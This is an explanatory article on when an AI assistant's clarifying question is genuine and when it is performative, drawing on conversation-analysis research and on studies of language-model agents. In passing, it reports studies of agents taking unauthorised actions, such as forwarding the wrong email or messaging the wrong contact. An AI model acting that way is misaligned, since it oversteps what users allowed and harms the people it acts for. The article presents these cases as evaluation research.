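# Telling genuine clarification from performative questioning in AI dialogue

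## When is an AI's question a genuine clarification?

A clarifying question is a question about what someone means or wants, asked before acting on their request. People often ask such questions to repair misunderstandings, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now ask them too. An assistant may ask because the request is unclear. It may also ask, in the same words, because it was instructed to, because its training favoured replies that contain questions, or out of something like habit.

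A genuine clarification is a question an assistant asks because the request leaves something unclear that affects the response. The user's answer can resolve it, and the assistant then uses that answer. A performative question has the same form, but the assistant asks it because of a rule, a reward or a habit rather than any ambiguity in the request. "Performative" does not imply an intent to deceive.

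Suppose a user with two contacts named Sam, Sam Okafor and Sam Reed, types "Email Sam that the meeting moves to Friday." If it is clear which meeting and which Friday the user means, only the recipient is ambiguous. Asking which Sam to email could prevent a misdirected message, while asking about almost anything else would only delay the task.

### Where an assistant's questions come from

An assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the text that could follow its input. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, treat those probabilities as a spread of plausible replies. They sample ten replies to the same request and compare them. One reply may contain a question and another may not, so a single reply is weak evidence about why a model asks.

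Developers first train a model to predict text from a large body of writing, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Much of post-training relies on rewards, which are scores that human raters or a program give to responses. The training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) suspect that rewards for helpful-looking answers explain why the models they studied could often label a query ambiguous but seldom asked about it, though they did not test this explanation.

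A system prompt, by contrast, leaves the model itself unchanged. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. A blog post, *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025), describes some of these instructions as quick fixes that the developer can drop once post-training has built the behaviour into the next model.

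The April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), tells the model to ask at the outset only when it cannot answer without the missing information, and to try a tool such as a calendar or a search before asking the person. The later prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a shorter rule that Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking a question. Two assistants built on the same model could therefore ask questions at very different rates purely because of a sentence that the user never sees.

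Researchers rarely have access to thousands of real users, so many experiments use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person. Baan and colleagues give theirs a hidden intent, for instance that a question about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is about the recorded version and not the tour. The assistant can learn this only by asking. If its question is off topic or unanswerable, the simulated user should reply "I don't know", so that the assistant gains nothing from a bad question.

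### Answering, guessing openly or asking

An assistant that receives an unclear request can answer one reading without mentioning others, answer one reading and state its assumption so that the user can correct it, or ask what the user meant. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, calls for the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants" with no hint of the sport, the assistant should ask which team or cover them all.

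In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) write that the decision depends on how much the user values speed over care and whether one reading dominates the others. Both factors matter for the two Sams. If the user writes to Sam Reed every day and last wrote to Sam Okafor three years ago, Reed is a sensible guess. But a guess is open only if the user can still correct it, as when the assistant drafts the message and shows Reed's address before sending. If the assistant mentions the guess only after sending, the user can't prevent a mistake. OpenAI gives a similar example of an irreversible mistake, in which a text for a spouse goes to an ex.

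### What the user can settle and what the user cannot

A request can be unclear because its wording fits several things or because a detail is missing. "Sam" is an example of the first kind, and so is "Who is Ben Stone?", a question from Su and Cardie's list, since several unrelated characters have that name. "Who was the president?" is an example of the second, since it has no answer without a year. *LHAW* (2026) separates the two by what happens if nobody asks for clarification. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a complete answer, though perhaps to the wrong question, but a task that is missing a critical detail cannot succeed. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) draws a similar line on linguistic grounds, between an expression that lacks an expected component and one that could refer to several things.

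A request is ambiguous, in the broad sense, when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. This includes requests that leave out a detail, because there is no sharp line between ambiguity and missing information. For example, "Who played Annie?" has three answers, and it makes no difference whether we attribute this to there being three film versions or to the user leaving out the year.

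People tend to leave out the same kinds of information when they query an AI. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of queries that three junior researchers gave an AI research tool, in 176 cases where the last version contained something new. The first version lacked the scope (a period, a place, a population) in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The user could have supplied most of this if asked, though someone who doesn't know the technical term may need options to choose from.

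A clarifying question cannot supply facts that the model lacks. Baan and colleagues gave models a set of real search questions, then the same questions rewritten to remove every ambiguity, which is about the best a clarifying question could achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7% because it mostly lacked the facts. The honest response is to admit this or look the fact up, since a question would wrongly imply that the user's wording was at fault.

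Whether a model has reason to ask for clarification also depends on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous because it has more than one correct answer, but a model that can produce only the 2016 answer has no reason to ask which film the user means.

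Whether an assistant that acts through tools asks for clarification can depend on what its search results show. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) varied how a lookup presented a second matching record, and agents went ahead without asking far more often when the result only counted the second match than when it listed it. If an assistant emails Sam Reed without asking which Sam the user meant, a reviewer should check whether the contact search also returned Sam Okafor before faulting the assistant.

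### Three conditions

The definition of a genuine clarification comes apart into three conditions:

1. Openness: the request leaves open something that matters to the response.
2. Cause: the assistant asks because that thing is open.
3. Use: the assistant uses the answer.

Openness depends on the response, not on the number of readings. In Tang and colleagues' formal account, two clarified versions of a question are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. If both Sams read a single shared mailbox, "Sam" still has two readings, but the assistant doesn't need to ask which one is meant. It also doesn't need to ask if it can read the calendar and the entry for the meeting lists only Sam Reed.

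Now take four questions that an assistant might put to the user with two Sams.

"Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" names the two candidates, and one word settles it.

Even when an assistant really is missing information, "Could you tell me more?" leaves the user to work out what is missing. The user may well reply with an unhelpful detail, such as that the meeting was on Thursday, and leave the assistant as uncertain as before. Some researchers now build this objection into their simulated users. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) answers "Which year?" with the year, but answers a request for more details by asking what specifically the assistant needs.

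If a user requests a one-line notice and the assistant asks "What tone would you like?", it is asking about something the user left unspecified, but tone hardly matters in such a notice, and the assistant hasn't asked about what does. The same question can be useful elsewhere. OpenAI's example of a request that merits clarification is a Valentine's card for a husband, where a reply that commits to neither romance nor humour would be of little use.

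When a user has already requested an email, answering yes to "Shall I write the email?" adds no information. Under OpenAI's guidance, an assistant need not pause for approval of steps that the request plainly requires. "Send this to Sam Reed?" is different because it gives the user a specific interpretation to confirm or reject.

An evaluator can judge all of this from one exchange, given the request, the contact list and whatever else the assistant could see. The evaluator can also check whether the assistant used the answer. If the user says "Reed" and the email goes to Okafor, the answer had no effect. If it goes to Reed, a stricter test is to rerun the exchange with "Okafor" as the answer and see whether the recipient changes. A correct outcome alone proves little, because an assistant that picks at random between two Sams is right half the time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in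 *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point to the same weakness in the medical benchmark MediQ, where one model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. They therefore score separately whether a model obtained enough information and whether it then reached the right answer.

The cause of a question is harder to establish. Suppose a user asks each of two assistants to email Sam, and the address book lists two Sams. Both assistants ask "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" and then email the one the user names. But one assistant's operator has instructed it to ask a question before every action. When the address book lists only one Sam, that assistant still asks about tone or whether it should go ahead, while the other simply sends the email. Their transcripts for the request with two Sams are identical, so we can't tell the assistants apart from that exchange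 alone.

The difference between genuine clarification and performative questioning lies in how an assistant behaves across many requests. Suppose two assistants each receive 100 requests where two contacts match and 100 where only one does. The first asks which contact is meant on all 200. The second asks on 90 of the ambiguous requests and 5 of the clear ones. Selectivity is the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones, so the first assistant scores zero and the second scores 85 percentage points. Deleting one of two matching contacts and rerunning the original request is a start, but it provides only two samples from a system whose replies vary between runs.

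"Because" here means only that the model would not have asked a question without the ambiguity. It doesn't imply anything about what goes on inside the model, including whether it wonders which Sam the user meant.

Not every rule about asking produces performative questions. The Opus 4.7 prompt ties asking to requests that the model cannot answer without more information. A model that follows it well asks when something is unclear and otherwise does the task, so its questions can meet the cause condition even though the model is following a written rule. "Ask a question before every action" is a question quota, a rule that any question satisfies. Questions asked under a quota can also have mixed causes. The rule explains why the assistant asks anything, and the two Sams explain why it asks about the recipient. That question is still useful to the user, but it is poor evidence that the assistant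 would notice the next unclear request without the rule.

### What each error costs

Silent guessing leads to wrong actions, and the two-Sams case is a standard example. One error that *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) lists for evaluators is finding several contacts with the right name and assuming one of them is correct. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is told to "email Alex about the launch", correctly picks the email tool, and writes to the wrong Alex. A check on whether the agent chose the right tool would miss this error. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) analysed 337 runs in which agents took unauthorised actions, such as forwarding one of two emails from Alice with the same subject line, and in 169 of them the result was visible outside the workspace.

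A wrong guess about what the user wants is harder to spot when the AI is writing a report. Wen and colleagues stripped details from research queries and gave both versions to three research agents. The reports from the stripped queries met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations were checked, the citations supported the text about as well as before, so a reader would not have noticed the problem by checking them.

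Needless questions take time, and enough of them defeat the purpose of having an assistant. They may also make users check the assistant's answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people work through everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers planted errors in some of the recommendations. For example, a user who needed the lock within a week and preferred to install it personally might get a self-install lock with a two-week delivery time. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the response (55 seconds on average, against 81) and felt less need to double-check it. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, against 39% in the other group. They were also more likely to accept a faulty response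 when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%).

These were good questions, and the responses followed the answers, so the experiment does not show that empty questions have the same effect. People may have checked less partly because the responses fitted their preferences better, and the design cannot separate that from the effect of being asked. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% against 61%. But the planted errors broke requirements that users had stated at the start, and the questions had not made the assistant more careful about those. If a pointless question gives users even part of the same reassurance, they will check a careless assistant's work less when it asks one.

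## How do people use questions to fix a misunderstanding?

In casual conversation, people mostly ask what someone meant because they can't go on without knowing, and rarely to follow a rule, so their questions are a useful standard of comparison for an assistant's. Sociologists have studied these questions closely since the 1970s, using a method called conversation analysis.

Conversation analysts record people talking in everyday settings and transcribe the recordings in detail, including words that break off halfway and silences measured in tenths of a second. They collect many instances of one practice, such as asking "Who?", and compare what comes just before and after each one. Albert and de Ruiter (2018) explain in *Repair* that they make no claims about what speakers privately think. The analysts treat two people as understanding each other if both carry on with what they were doing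 and neither raises a problem.

### From trouble source to resumption

Repair is the set of practices by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The classic account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks. They preferred "repair" to "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake. One of their speakers says "the bell r-", stops, and restarts with "the doorbell rang", although there was nothing wrong with "bell". Other speakers make obvious errors that nobody repairs. Schegloff and colleagues concluded that any stretch of talk can be a trouble source, meaning the part that a repair deals with.

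If asking about something were enough to make it a trouble source, every question would have one, including those an assistant asks only to satisfy a rule. An evaluator therefore has to look for the trouble in the user's request itself.

A short exchange from the 1977 paper shows a complete repair. One person mentions that Sibbie's sister had a baby boy. The other asks "Who?", hears "Sibbie's sister", and says "Oh really?" The mention of the sister is the trouble source, "Who?" initiates the repair, and the repeated phrase completes it. The conversation then resumes with "Oh really?", which is probably how the listener would have reacted at once if they had caught who the news was about.

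When people return to the interrupted conversation after a question is answered, they show what the question was for. Schegloff and colleagues describe trouble hearing or understanding as an obstacle to the reply that should come next, and the listener asks a question to remove it. Similarly, an assistant that asks "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" delays an email so that it goes to the right person.

Some attempts fail. In another recording, Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger replies "Forget it," so nobody completes the repair Ken initiated.

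### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Either the speaker of the trouble source or someone else can initiate a repair, and either can complete it. That gives four types, here with examples from Schegloff and colleagues:

| | The speaker completes it | A listener completes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker initiates it** | A woman talking about people who were leaving "this year" changes it to "I mean this quarter". | A man can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and his listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
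| **A listener initiates it** | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well, he was." | A speaker says that a group was "playing around", and the listener substitutes "fooling around". |

Most clarifying questions belong in the lower left cell, since the listener asks and the speaker settles the matter. This is other-initiated self-repair.

People correct themselves far more often than they correct each other. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" means a pattern in how conversation is organised, not a wish. One reason is that speakers get the first chance to fix a remark, while they are still making it. Listeners also hold back. In one recording of three children playing water tag, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan lets him get to ten before asking "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?"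 He repeats the mistake, Nancy asks "Eleven?", and he finally says "Seven, eight, nine, ten." Neither girl supplies the missing number, though both evidently know it.

Listeners often wait a little before asking a question, even after the speaker has finished. Albert and de Ruiter cite measurements by the linguist Kobin Kendrick in which questions that initiate repair most often came after about 700 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 300 milliseconds for an ordinary change of speaker. The delay gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem and the listener time to work it out. In a typed exchange, the user corrects the message before sending it, and the assistant sees only the final version.

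Schegloff and colleagues also explain why listeners seldom correct a remark outright. Someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, and usually does. The main exception they mention is adults talking to children, where correction helps to teach. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that can already tell what a user means. If a user types "Emial Sam Reed" and the assistant asks "Did you mean 'email'?", the question shows that the assistant had already understood the word and didn't need to ask.

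### From "Huh?" to "You mean ...?"

A listener who has missed something can be more or less exact about what it was. Schegloff and colleagues list five main formats in English, from the least exact to the most:

1. "Huh?" or "What?" One speaker asks whether a man ever got married. The listener says "Huh?", and the speaker has to ask the question again.
2. A question word such as "Who?", "Where?" or "When?" A speaker who has to go to Lila's hears "Where?" and repeats the name.
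3. Part of the remark plus a question word. Sue complains about sleeping near a highway with "all these semis" going by. Bob asks "All the what?", and she answers "Semis."
4. Part of the remark on its own. A student says she is home by "one ten". Her friend asks "One ten?", and she changes it to two o'clock, because one ten is when her class ends.
5. "You mean" plus a candidate understanding, a reading that the listener offers for confirmation. A visitor is staying until Monday, and the listener asks whether that means a week from tomorrow. The visitor says yes.

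The formats also divide the work differently. Saying "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort, but the speaker has to guess what went wrong and may have to repeat everything. Offering a candidate understanding takes more effort, because the listener must come up with a plausible reading. The speaker can then confirm it with one word or easily reject it. Blunt corrections are rare in the recordings, but many of them come straight after a question of this kind, because the listener has invited them. Similarly, an assistant that asks "Send this to Sam Reed?" makes it easy for the user to reply "No, Okafor."

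Speakers treat some formats as better than others. The person who asked about Monday began with "Til-", the start of a partial repeat, and dropped it for the more exact "you mean". People also tend to move to a more exact format when a first question fails. In one conversation about a cousin who teaches, the listener asks "Where?" and is told "Columbia", then asks "Columbia?" and is told yes, and finally asks "You mean Manhattan?" This guess is wrong, but it is the only one of the three questions that exposes the misunderstanding. The listener has apparently been thinking of Columbia University in New York, while the speaker means a place called Columbia. The partial repeat confirmed the word but not what it referred to, just as "Yes, Sam" in reply to an assistant's "Sam?" would not identify which Sam the user meant.

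Candidate understandings can slow a conversation, but Albert and de Ruiter consider them the most secure way to check what someone means. People use them when they arrange times and places, where a mistake would be inconvenient. In one of their examples, a mother checks whether her daughter's plan is for seven in the morning, and the daughter says it is for the evening.

### The same system in twelve languages

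The 1977 paper drew on English conversations and did not measure how often people use each format. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the earlier paper's ideas on 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed informal conversations among family and friends, often during meals or games. They searched 48.5 hours of conversation for all other-initiated repairs and found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

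The researchers grouped the questions into three basic types. An open request, such as "Huh?", doesn't specify the problem. A restricted request, such as "Who?", is about one part of the remark. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", gives a possible version of the remark for confirmation. All three types occurred in all 12 languages and together made up 92% of cases on average.

Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that "people choose the most specific repair initiator possible". Their main evidence is how the use of open requests varies with the situation. They estimate a 39% chance that a listener would choose an open request in ordinary conditions. The chance rose to 78% if noise occurred during the original remark, and to 76% if people were talking over each other or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 9% if the remark answered a question, as answers are easier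 to anticipate. After one attempt at repair had failed, fewer than one in five follow-up questions were open requests.

The 39% figure is a reason not to read the principle too strictly. Even with no noise, overlap or competing activity, people often said the equivalent of "Huh?" Some may have had trouble that the coding didn't capture, such as a lapse of attention, but others may have said it because it took less effort.

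The study also measured how much each person contributes to a repair. Open requests averaged 3.7 transcribed characters, restricted requests 10.4 and restricted offers 13.0. As the questions became more specific, the answers became shorter relative to the original remark. On average, the question and answer together were about as long as the remark they repaired. When the researchers matched repairs with remarks at random, the repairs were 1.7 times as long. Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in how listeners share the work, since a listener could always say "Huh?" and leave it to the other person.

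People don't always share the work of fixing a misunderstanding evenly. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* (Sidnell and Vũ, 2024) examined 96 repairs in conversations among Vietnamese friends and colleagues in Hanoi. The older person regularly said "huh?" and left the younger one to sort out the problem. Younger speakers tended to repeat what an older person had said and ask for confirmation, sometimes just after receiving a clear answer to their own question. The sample was small, with 19 people in five recordings, but it shows that the form of a question can reflect rank as well as trouble understanding. An assistant that repeats every instruction back to the user resembles the younger speakers, and the repetition is weak evidence that any particular instruction was unclear.

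### When nobody notices in time

A listener can ask about a problem only after noticing it. Often the listener misunderstands a remark without realizing it, and their response reveals the misunderstanding.

This is possible because people show how they have understood a remark by what they do next. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, pointed out that analysts can use this too. If B apologises after A has spoken, B has taken A's remark as a complaint. Analysts call this check the next-turn proof procedure, although it only gives evidence of how B took the remark and does not prove what A meant. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, shows how much even a routine reply can reveal. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has understood that the other person has finished speaking, has asked a question,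 and wants a brief answer.

A speaker can compare the response to a remark with what they meant and correct any mismatch. Schegloff calls this third position repair, because the original remark comes first, the mistaken response second and the correction third. In one of his examples, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer "which ones are closed, and which ones are open". He says "Most of them" and starts pointing them out. She says that she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!", checks that she wants to know about the closed ones, and begins again with "Broadway". The engineer had not asked for clarification at first because the question seemed clear to him.

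These corrections tend to follow a set order. The speaker often opens with "No", rejects the mistaken reading ("I don't mean the shelters") and supplies the right one ("I mean the roads"). Any of these parts can be missing. Schegloff calls this kind of repair the last systematic opportunity to catch a misunderstanding, though he also found a few cases where the listener caught one later. In one, a visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks for one that hangs on the wall, she realises that he wants a calendar to keep and says, "Oh, you want one."

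A correction such as "No, I meant Sam Okafor" suggests that the assistant guessed when it could have asked. But the user can object only if the assistant's reply shows which Sam it chose, as in "I've emailed Sam Reed" rather than just "Done".

### Repair in writing

Most of this research concerns people who can hear or see each other. Online forums are a closer parallel to typing to an assistant, because people can reread what others wrote and leave whenever they like. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, examined 3,750 discussions from 25 Reddit communities. They coded a sample by hand, trained a language model to recognise questions that initiate repair, and ran it on all 157,667 posts and comments. The model detected at least one such question in 58% of the discussions. For example, when someone asked for an explanation of the physics term "potential difference",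 a reader replied "Gravitational? Electrical?" and got the answer "Electrical please".

Of the repair initiations that the model identified, 44.8% received no reply. In the hand-coded sample, the original writer completed 187 repairs, someone else completed 102, and 66 (just under a fifth) remained incomplete. The 44.8% may include many questions that had little to do with misunderstanding. Even the human coders counted "But why can't you?", though the reader who asked it seems to have understood the answer and wanted the reason for it. The rate of initiations was highest in a community where users interview celebrities and other guests, so ordinary interview questions probably added to the count.

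Still, a question on a forum is easier to ignore than one asked face to face, where repair nearly always succeeds quickly. Goddard and Gillespie also point to the short threads, which averaged 3.6 turns, because a question in the last comment goes unanswered. A user who wants an assistant to do something has more reason to reply than a stranger on Reddit does. But some users will close the window or start again with a new request, so an unanswered question may have been worth asking.

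Vague questions were very rare. The hand-coded sample contained 189 restricted offers and 158 restricted requests, but only 8 open requests. One likely reason is that written comments remove most of the conditions that lead people to say "Huh?" Background noise doesn't matter, and a reader who loses concentration can reread the comment.

### What to look for in an assistant's question

When an assistant asks for clarification, an evaluator can look for the same features as in repair between people: a trouble source in the request, a question as specific as the assistant can make it, an answer that completes the repair, and a return to the task. If the assistant has already seen both Sams' full names and asks only "Who do you mean?", it leaves the user to do work the assistant could have done. If the user answers "Reed" and the assistant then asks what tone the user would like, it has not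 yet returned to the task.

How specific a question should be depends on what information the assistant has. An assistant with no access to the address book can't name the two Sams, so "Which Sam?" may be the best question it can ask. The form of a question also doesn't reliably identify the problem. Albert and de Ruiter report that there seems to be no systematic link between the kind of trouble people have and the form of repair they choose, and "What?" can also express disbelief.

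A vague question can therefore be genuine, like saying "What?" to someone who spoke while a train was passing. Suppose a user pastes in instructions that arrive as broken characters. The assistant has no name to ask about and no interpretation to check, so "I can't read this. Could you send it again?" is as specific as it can be.

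## When do people go ahead without asking?

Most remarks in a conversation don't prompt a clarifying question, although many are ambiguous. Someone who hears "Sam's running late" in an office with two Sams usually knows which one, because only one is due at the meeting. Listeners resolve much of the ambiguity from what they and the speaker both know, and they leave some of the rest unresolved.

Two people's common ground is what they mutually take each other to know and accept. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people can't begin to coordinate without a vast amount of it. If an assistant finds two Sams in the address book but the user has forgotten that Sam Okafor is in there, the existence of two Sams is not common ground. But if the user and the assistant have just spent ten minutes on Sam Reed's contract, both can take "Sam" to mean Reed, and asking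 which Sam would waste the user's time.

### Understanding well enough

Saying something doesn't make it common ground, because the listener may have missed or misunderstood it. Grounding is the work of establishing that the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan's standard for this, the grounding criterion, is modest. Both parties must believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which varies with what people are doing. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) gives the example of a man telling someone where he lives. A listener who has to find the house needs to understand exactly, while one making small talk at a party can let most of it pass.

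In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) divide grounding into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, a man asks "how much does Norman get off", the listener says "pardon", and the man repeats the question. The listener then answers "oh, only Friday and Monday", which shows that he has understood.

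Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, moving on to a relevant next step, saying "uh huh" or nodding, demonstrating what one has understood (for example with a paraphrase), and repeating the speaker's exact words. People use the stronger kinds when details matter. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

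A listener who carries on without asking has therefore not skipped grounding, and neither has an assistant that shows the user a draft addressed to Sam Reed.

### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that people try to minimise the work that speaker and listener do together, from the first mention of something until both accept that they have understood each other. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may not have time to find the perfect description, or may not know what the listener will recognise. Offering a rough description and letting the listener ask can then take less work overall than making the description clear enough to need no questions.

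They tested this account with an experiment. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to arrange a second set in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time. The pairs had an error rate of 2%.

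In the first round, one director described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth round, this had become "The ice skater." Across all pairs, the director's average fell from 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure to 8 words and about one turn. Matchers also asked fewer questions. They requested more description for 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. They offered a detail for the director to confirm, such as "kind of standing up?", for 37% of placements in the first round and 2% in the last. Exchanges in which the director named a figure and the matcher simply accepted it rose from 18% to 84%. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) cites several other studies in which pairs became more efficient in the same way.

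The matchers could stop asking because their earlier questions had established what the descriptions meant. "The ice skater" would mean little to someone who walked in during the sixth round, but it was clear to the two people who had agreed on it. Similarly, an evaluator who reads only a user's latest message can wrongly fault an assistant for not asking about something the conversation had already settled.

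The experiment is weaker evidence that people tolerate vagueness that is never resolved. The pairs were trying to place every card correctly, so they presumably set a high criterion, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that their findings don't bear directly on the "current purposes" part of the theory. They base that part on everyday conversation, where listeners may cause offence or look slow if they question a description the speaker seemed to think was adequate. Listeners may therefore tolerate some uncertainty, or even pretend to understand, and trust that the gap will fill in later or won't matter. People's reluctance to ask is thus partly social, and an assistant has no reason to copy that part because it has no such embarrassment to avoid.

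### What a question costs

How much effort a question takes depends on the medium. In speech, a listener can say "Who?" and have the answer within a second or so. Typing is slower, and taking turns requires more work. Clark and Brennan illustrate the difference with a 1984 study by Cohen, in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, a tutor would mention a little blue cap and wait for the student to say "Yep" before explaining where to put it. Tutors who used a keyboard tended to identify the part and give the instruction in a single message. They checked less often because each check took more effort, and Clark and Brennan expect more misunderstandings as a result.

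Chatting with an assistant resembles the keyboard condition, except that nearly all of the effort falls on the user. A model can produce a question almost instantly, but the user has to read it, work out the answer and type it. When people question each other, the person asking also spends some effort, which discourages idle questions. An assistant has no comparable restraint unless it is trained or instructed to take the user's effort into account.

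An agent working unattended is more like someone communicating by email. Suppose a user sets an agent a long task in the evening and goes to bed. If the agent asks a question at midnight, it may have to wait until morning for an answer, without knowing whether the user has seen the question. But if it guesses wrong, it may have built hours of work on that guess by morning. Clark and Brennan point out that mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes, and that when messages don't arrive at once, people try hard not to rely on others to fix misunderstandings.

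This suggests that an agent should ask all its important questions in one message before the user leaves. If something unclear comes up later, the agent can first do the work that doesn't depend on the answer, choose steps that are easy to undo, and note what it assumed. For example, an agent that doesn't know which Sam the user meant might ask while the user is still there, but once the user has left, it might stop work only if the next step is to send the email.

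The risk grows when several agents pass work along. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state whose AI assistant turns a vague instruction into a letter to a defence ministry. The ministry's assistant takes the letter as an order, and the minister reads only an urgent-sounding summary. This invented case illustrates how a misreading could get through when no step includes a chance to ask.

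### Builders who guessed

If people ask only when it seems worth the effort, they should often not ask about ambiguous phrases. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) checked this in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, using 100 typed dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. In each dialogue, a builder who could place and remove coloured blocks had to rely on instructions from an architect, who could see the target structure but could not build.

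The dialogues contained 182 clarification questions, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?" Madge and colleagues report these as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances. Those percentages would require a total of about 5,900, but the paper lists only 3,343 utterances, so the percentages are probably based on shorter units of talk. The shares would be 5.4% and 6.5% of the 3,343 utterances. About three quarters of the dialogues contained at least one question of each kind.

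People almost never asked about ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end", which could refer to more than one thing. Experts had marked 40 of these, 24 referring to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world. Madge and colleagues found only one that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. The ambiguity often didn't matter. For example, when an architect says "that's perfect", it makes little difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower.

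Builders did ask what colour the blocks should be, which way a row should run, or whether a pattern was about to repeat. They also often built something first and then asked "is this right?", which let the architect look at the result and correct any mistake.

The researchers then gave language models the same conversations, up to a point where a person had asked something or where a reference was ambiguous. They counted the questions in the models' replies. For the 16 ambiguous references to the game world, one person also judged whether each question addressed the ambiguity:

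| | Questions in total | Questions about the 16 ambiguous references |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | not counted this way | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B with the instruction "Think step by step" | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B with a worked example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more about ambiguous references than people do and less about the task, and that reasoning makes them ask more often and more relevantly. The difference on ambiguous references is real but small. Even the model that did best asked about only 5 of the 16, though it asked 383 questions in total. The paper gives no count to support the claim that models ask less about the task, and several of its examples show a model asking about colour, position or direction much as the human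 builder did.

The instructions may also explain some of the models' questions. The builder prompt required that the model "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the reply format had a field for one. In the worked example, a builder asked which of three blue blocks the architect meant. Because that question is about an ambiguous reference, Llama 2 may have improved from 0 to 3 by copying the example rather than by reasoning better. The researchers also tested the models only at points that might call for a question. Without a set of clear instructions for comparison, it is impossible to calculate how selective the models were, or to know how many of the 383 questions Llama 3.3 would have asked anyway.

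The human results still show that ambiguous wording alone does not justify a question, because people regularly go ahead without asking when either reading leads to the same next step. An evaluator who counts every ambiguous word as a missed opportunity to ask would fault most of these builders.

### Guesses that a question would have prevented

The builders were sometimes wrong to go ahead without asking. In one game, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The builder guessed, was told "that but on the other side", and had to make extensive changes. A model given the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks. In another game, the architect said "the previous one", and the builder placed blocks around the wrong one and had to redo the work. Here the model offered two readings and asked which was right.

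In both cases, a question would probably have saved work. But Madge and colleagues picked these examples to show what can go wrong, and they did not measure how often guesses succeeded or how much time the models' questions would have taken. Some of those questions were also awkward. Llama 3.3 gave two sets of coordinates when it asked which end was "the red end", and a player looking at coloured blocks might struggle to interpret them.

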